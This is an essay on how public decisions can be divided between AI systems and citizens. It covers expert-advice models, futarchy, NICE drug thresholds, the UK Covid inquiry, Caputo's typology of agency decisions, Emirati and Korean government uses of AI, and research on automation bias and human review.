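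*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,198 people considered the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. In 49.0% of their answers they wanted the government to use less AI, in 31.7% they thought the level was right, and in 19.3% they wanted more. Different participants had read different descriptions of how the government used AI, so these figures are not a simple measure of public opinion. Attitudes may also have changed since both experiments, as AI has become more capable and familiar.

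Whether people accept a decision depends partly on how it treats those who lose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and displays them next to predicted support for each option. All 181 participants saw decisions go against their wishes, but those who explored the display thought the process more legitimate and trusted it more. They had learned why other people wanted something different, which is a good reason to accept losing. A persuasive machine might produce the same trust without giving people such a reason, so high trust ratings in a survey would not show that it had a right to decide.

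## How can the work be divided between machines and the public?

Citizens who keep the final say still have to decide how much of the work to give to machines. Governments had the same problem with human experts long before AI, and their attempts to solve it are a useful guide to what machines might do.

### Who chooses the ends?

In an essay from the 1960s, Habermas described three ways for experts and politicians to share a decision. In the decisionist model, which he associated with Weber, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. In the technocratic model, politicians carry out whatever the analysis seems to require, so experts effectively decide. In the pragmatist model, which he credited to Dewey, experts and politicians revise ends and means together.

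Suppose the council asks a machine which project would prevent the most deaths in the town, and it recommends the flood wall. Under the technocratic model, the machine only has to find a means to the council's stated end, so it need not report effects outside the town, and the town builds the wall. Under the pragmatist model, the machine also reports that the wall would push floodwater into a village downstream. The council had not considered the village, so it adds the village's safety to its aims and asks for a new design.

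Habermas preferred the pragmatist model. He saw no reason to expect more powerful technical reasoning to settle questions about how people should live, and he wanted the exchange between experts and politicians to be part of a wider public discussion. One drawback of this model is that voters may not know whom to blame for aims that advisers helped to shape.

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, described how advisers can help with a decision without choosing its aims. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he compared advisers to people helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker provides a guide to all of them. Pielke thought brokers were most useful when people disagree about values or the facts are uncertain. They are less useful when a tornado is coming and everybody wants to live, because people then need to know where it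 is heading rather than see a list of options.

Even a broker has to leave some options out, and Pielke thought a varied committee would choose which ones better than a single adviser would. A council could ask several AI systems for options, though systems trained on similar text might overlook the same ones.

### Voting on values and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a much stricter separation, called futarchy, in 2000. Voters or their representatives define a measure of welfare, and betting markets are used to choose the policies expected to raise it.

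Suppose the town will score its welfare from 0 to 100 in ten years. It opens one market for the wall and another for the clinic, and a contract in either market pays $1 for each point of the final score. If wall contracts trade at $62 and clinic contracts at $60, the town builds the wall, cancels the clinic trades and returns the money. Before the decision, a trader who expected the wall to lead to a score of 65 could buy wall contracts at $62 and expect to make $3 on each. Her buying would push the price up, so the price reflects what traders know. AI systems that forecast well could trade too.

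The measure still has to contain the value judgement. If it gives preventing a death 10 times as many points as adding a year of life, traders who accept the original forecasts will favour the clinic, but at 30 times as many, the same forecasts will lead them to favour the wall. A promise to the people by the river would not count unless someone had included it in the measure. Hanson answers that voters can revise the measure, but Oregon's commissioners discovered what their formula had left out only when they saw its results.

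Critics also worry that rich people could buy the result they want. Hanson replies that a manipulator who pushes a price too high offers easy profits to everyone else. In a laboratory experiment he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders who were paid to distort prices did not make them less accurate. But in a larger experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on a play-money site, and the effect on prices had faded but was still visible 60 days later.

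Futarchy also makes some manipulation cheap. Someone who wants to stop the wall could sell wall contracts at a low price. If her sales pushed the market price down enough, the town would build the clinic instead and cancel her trades, so she would lose no money.

The prices can also mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose a wall would raise the town's score by 5 points whether the river is dangerous (from 50 to 55) or calm (from 70 to 75). Engineers have done a secret survey, and traders expect the town to build only if the survey found danger. They will price contracts at $55 if the town builds and $70 if it doesn't. The wall then seems to lower the score by 15 points, when it would really raise it by 5. Hanson thinks this problem arises mainly when decision-makers know something that traders don't. He suggests letting insiders trade and making a small share of decisions at random,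 though a town might not want to decide on a flood wall that way.

The trials have mostly involved cryptocurrency organisations. Since late 2023, MetaDAO has used paired markets to accept or reject proposals based on how they are expected to affect its token's price. In 2025 another network, Optimism, let forecasters pick projects for grants, measuring each project by the value of the money deposited in it. The forecasters bet with play money, and their predictions were far too high. Investors in a token can agree that they want its price to rise, but a town has no such obvious measure, and its traders would have to wait ten years to be paid.

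### A threshold and a committee

England has a less radical system for deciding which new medicines its health service should pay for. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares each medicine with existing treatment and calculates the extra cost of each quality-adjusted year, the unit that Oregon used. According to NICE, the standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted year.

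Suppose a new drug costs £13,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds 0.4 quality-adjusted years. That is £32,500 per quality-adjusted year, which is within the new range but above the old one of £20,000 to £30,000. The independent committees that apply the threshold can also consider other factors. NICE can accept a higher price for a medicine that reduces health inequalities, such as a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, and its range for very rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000. Since 2022 it has also multiplied the benefits of treating the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, which gives some weight to the rule of rescue that Oregon's first formula left out.

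A machine could do much of the factual work. It could estimate how long patients will live and how well, and check the manufacturer's model for errors. It could also estimate what the health service gives up when it pays for a new drug, which NICE's committees still have to consider. In 2015 economists at the University of York estimated that ordinary NHS care gains one quality-adjusted year for about £13,000. If that is right, giving the drug to 1,000 patients would add 400 quality-adjusted years, but the £13 million it would cost could have added about 1,000 elsewhere in the NHS.

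The government chose a much higher figure partly for other reasons. NICE said the higher thresholds were meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* calls this NICE's first formal increase since it was founded in 1999, and says the health service could spend 25% more on new medicines as a result. NICE already recommended 91% of the roughly 70 medicines or new uses it evaluated, and expected to recommend three to five more a year.

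Whether to support an industry when other patients would lose out is a value judgement, and NICE says it is right for the government to decide how much to spend on medicines. But when ministers proposed a power to direct NICE's threshold, 40% of the written responses raised concerns about political interference, according to *Changes to NICE regulations*. Both positions are reasonable. Voters can hold a minister responsible for a threshold that applies to every drug. If ministers decided drug by drug, they might favour the most famous patient or the company with the best lobbyists.

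### "Following the science"

In the first months of the Covid pandemic, British ministers described their decisions as if scientists had made them. The public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett found that the phrase "following the science", or a variation of it, was used at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett (2025) concludes in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that the phrase made it harder to tell advice from policy and obscured ministers' responsibility for their choices.

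A lockdown prevents infections, but it also closes schools, puts people out of work and leaves some people alone for months. Scientists could estimate some of these effects, but ministers were responsible for weighing them against one another. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the inquiry that he had realised by the end of February 2020 that many decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. Hallett notes that the government's public messages did not reflect this.

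The public could not easily see the weighing that did happen. The government's main scientific advisory group, SAGE, began publishing its papers in March 2020 and its minutes in May. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reposts the inquiry's summary, says that the process for giving economic and social advice was much more opaque. Keir Starmer, prime minister when the inquiry reported, told Parliament that the inquiry had found that advice lacked proper economic and social modelling, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025). Ministers therefore had detailed models of the virus but much poorer estimates of how the restrictions would affect people's lives. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* adds that the Cabinet was often sidelined and that decision-makers did not adequately consider the harm to vulnerable people.

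Separating ends from means also caused trouble, because SAGE's members did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said they were slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers could not properly consider a policy that nobody had modelled. This supports Habermas's pragmatist model, in which experts and politicians would have discussed lockdowns early. Advisers also rarely learned what became of their work, and one said it seemed to disappear "into a black hole".

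The inquiry estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In January, a capable machine might have modelled lockdowns and their effects on schools and jobs. It could also have explained the results as often as ministers needed. The chief scientific adviser's notes from the time describe Johnson struggling with doubling times and with the difference between relative and absolute risk.

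Hallett wants advisers in future emergencies to offer ministers a range of options, much as Pielke recommended, and to state how confident they are. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends that governments routinely publish economic and social advice as well as scientific advice. Both recommendations would apply equally well to advice from AI. A minister who claimed to be following the AI could avoid responsibility even more easily than one who claimed to be following scientists, since journalists can at least question a scientist at a press conference.

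### Sorting decisions by type

The American legal scholar Nicholas Caputo has proposed a way to decide where government agencies should use AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sorts their decisions into three types:

| Type of decision | Example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying fairly clear criteria to many cases | Deciding whether someone's illness meets the legal definition of disability | Process applications, flag unusual cases and explain refusals |
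| Making technical rules from complex evidence | Setting a limit on air pollution | Summarise the evidence, run models and expose the assumptions |
| Choosing between important values | Balancing privacy against security in surveillance | Show the trade-offs, and who would gain or lose, but leave the choice to people |

Caputo thinks AI could improve ordinary casework a great deal. Instead of sending a standard refusal letter, it could tell a disabled woman that her evidence did not show she was unable to do desk work, and explain what evidence would help on appeal. Mistakes would also be easier to correct. When a court overturns one official's decision, thousands of other officials may keep making the same mistake, but a correction to a shared system applies to every later case.

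For choices between values, Caputo warns of "values laundering", which also worried Betz. For example, an agency might ask AI to find the best balance between privacy and security and then present the answer as a neutral calculation. Caputo would have the system describe how each option would affect different people, so that elected bodies could choose. He admits that the way the system frames the options could also manipulate the people choosing.

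His categories are useful, but most real decisions contain more than one type. He mentions a recent American rule on fine particles in the air, which changed one number, took three years and drew 700,000 comments. How many people a given level of pollution makes ill is a factual question, but the law also requires an "adequate" margin of safety, and deciding what is adequate takes a value judgement. Even simple casework can include value judgements that someone made earlier. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. A computer can apply this rule perfectly, but the rule may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

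It would therefore be better to sort the questions within each decision than whole decisions. Caputo's other proposals would help. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results and every new version. If an update amounted to a change in the rule, the agency would have to go through a new public process. Suppose a new model refuses 2% more disability claims than the old one under the same written criteria. The agency may have made the rule stricter without anyone deciding to, and under Caputo's proposal someone would have to explain why.

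### How governments use AI now

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026, which Caputo cites. They classed 445 of these, about one in eight, as high-impact, meaning the use can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Many of the others are office tasks, such as searching or summarising documents.

The Social Security Administration has for years used a predictive model to find disability claims that it is very likely to approve, so that staff can deal with them quickly. The model estimates how likely a claim is to succeed, which is a factual question, but putting the easiest claims ahead of those from the poorest applicants or the people who have waited longest is a value choice.

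The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2026, when its government announced a plan to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, calling AI an "executive partner" that could act without human intervention. In late November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared technical platform for the agents, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

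Much of the work given to machines so far is routine. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that AI renews some licences and medical appointments in Abu Dhabi and helps connect homes in Dubai to electricity and water. Few people would mind a machine checking whether a shop has a valid lease, since that is a factual question. But Abu Dhabi's Executive Council has also used AI to analyse proposals and write summaries before its meetings. Summarising a proposal requires judging which of its effects are important enough to mention.

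The government has also had to decide which services to leave out. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports that Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said about 70% of services had some tolerance for AI, while in the other 30% the risk of a mistake was "higher than our tolerance". The article adds that every agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions for people and other AI systems to audit. Engineers can measure how often an agent makes mistakes, but deciding how many a service can tolerate is a value judgement, as in Rudner's comparison of drugs and belt buckles. Residents who disagree with the minister's answer can't vote him out, because the country is a federation of monarchies that doesn't allow political parties.

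Tax auditing, another task for which the government has launched agents, depends heavily on its goal, although it seems factual. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2023) found that the US tax authority audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process did not use race. The authority had concentrated on wrongly claimed tax credits, which mostly go to people on low incomes. A system that looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have audited black taxpayers more often. Making the software better at its original goal would not have revealed this choice between goals.

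Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the Emirati plan reckless and object that the government will judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt AI. They point to Arkansas and Idaho, which replaced nurses with algorithms to decide how much home care people needed. Some people with severe disabilities lost between 20% and 50% of their care before courts intervened. But Rystrøm and colleagues warn against applying lessons from one kind of system to another. Robodebt's software followed rules written by people, so investigators could find the faulty step. Modern agents don't work entirely from written rules, so their mistakes are harder to trace. But such an agent might notice that it was about to halve a paralysed man's care and check with an official first.

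South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, used AI to defend his decision to invite the heads of two agencies, one that investigates serious crimes and one that prosecutes them, to Cabinet meetings. Critics said this threatened the agencies' independence, since they might have to investigate the president or his party. On 21 October 2026, Lee published an answer from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, excluding the agency heads would contradict the law that places the agencies under the president's authority.

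Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that one received the answer that attendance could make the agencies seem less independent, and another that regular attendance was inappropriate. One lawmaker accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The answers Lee and the opposition received need not conflict, because the law may allow the agency heads to attend even if it would be unwise to invite them.

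Lee's office said he had only checked facts about the law. What the law says is largely a factual matter, but the answer he posted went further. 聯合新聞網's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026) reprints it in Korean. The answer dismisses the critics' argument as sophistry and says that excluding the agency heads would put the agencies beyond democratic control. The value question in dispute was how to weigh democratic control against independence, and Lee had published a machine's opinion on it as if it were a legal fact.

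### Can people check the machine?

Governments often promise that a person will review what the machine recommends. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* objects that AI can influence the human judgement that is supposed to control it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people watched instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with help from a computer. Those with the computer missed problems it did not report, and sometimes followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

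Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, though, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because their experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

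Evidence from real work is also encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they couldn't see the correct one. The staff had other information about each family, which gave them a way to notice errors.

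The evidence from bail decisions is less encouraging. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. In such studies, an override counts as a mistake if it leads to more missed court dates or new arrests. But a judge who released a mother because her children had nobody else to look after them might have knowingly accepted that risk.

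Human review can increase errors if the machine is very accurate. Suppose an official checks 100 decisions a day, and the machine gets 2 of them wrong. She catches one of the mistakes but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 98 correct decisions, which is about 3. The day ends with about 4 errors instead of 2. As the machine becomes more accurate, she has fewer mistakes to catch and has to be more careful not to add her own. A review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.

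Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He argued that such policies can make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for its failures onto the staff who use it. He would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that any proposed human oversight works.

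Agencies can test their reviewers. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them, and a benefits office could similarly plant wrong decisions among the real ones. The office could also ask officials for their own answer before showing them the machine's. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), measures of this kind made participants less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI, though participants liked them less than simpler designs.

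Nobody can plant a wrong answer about how to weigh lives against years of life, but the councillors could still write down their own ratios and reasons before seeing the machine's recommendation. If they all then moved towards its figure, they could ask what they had learned from it.
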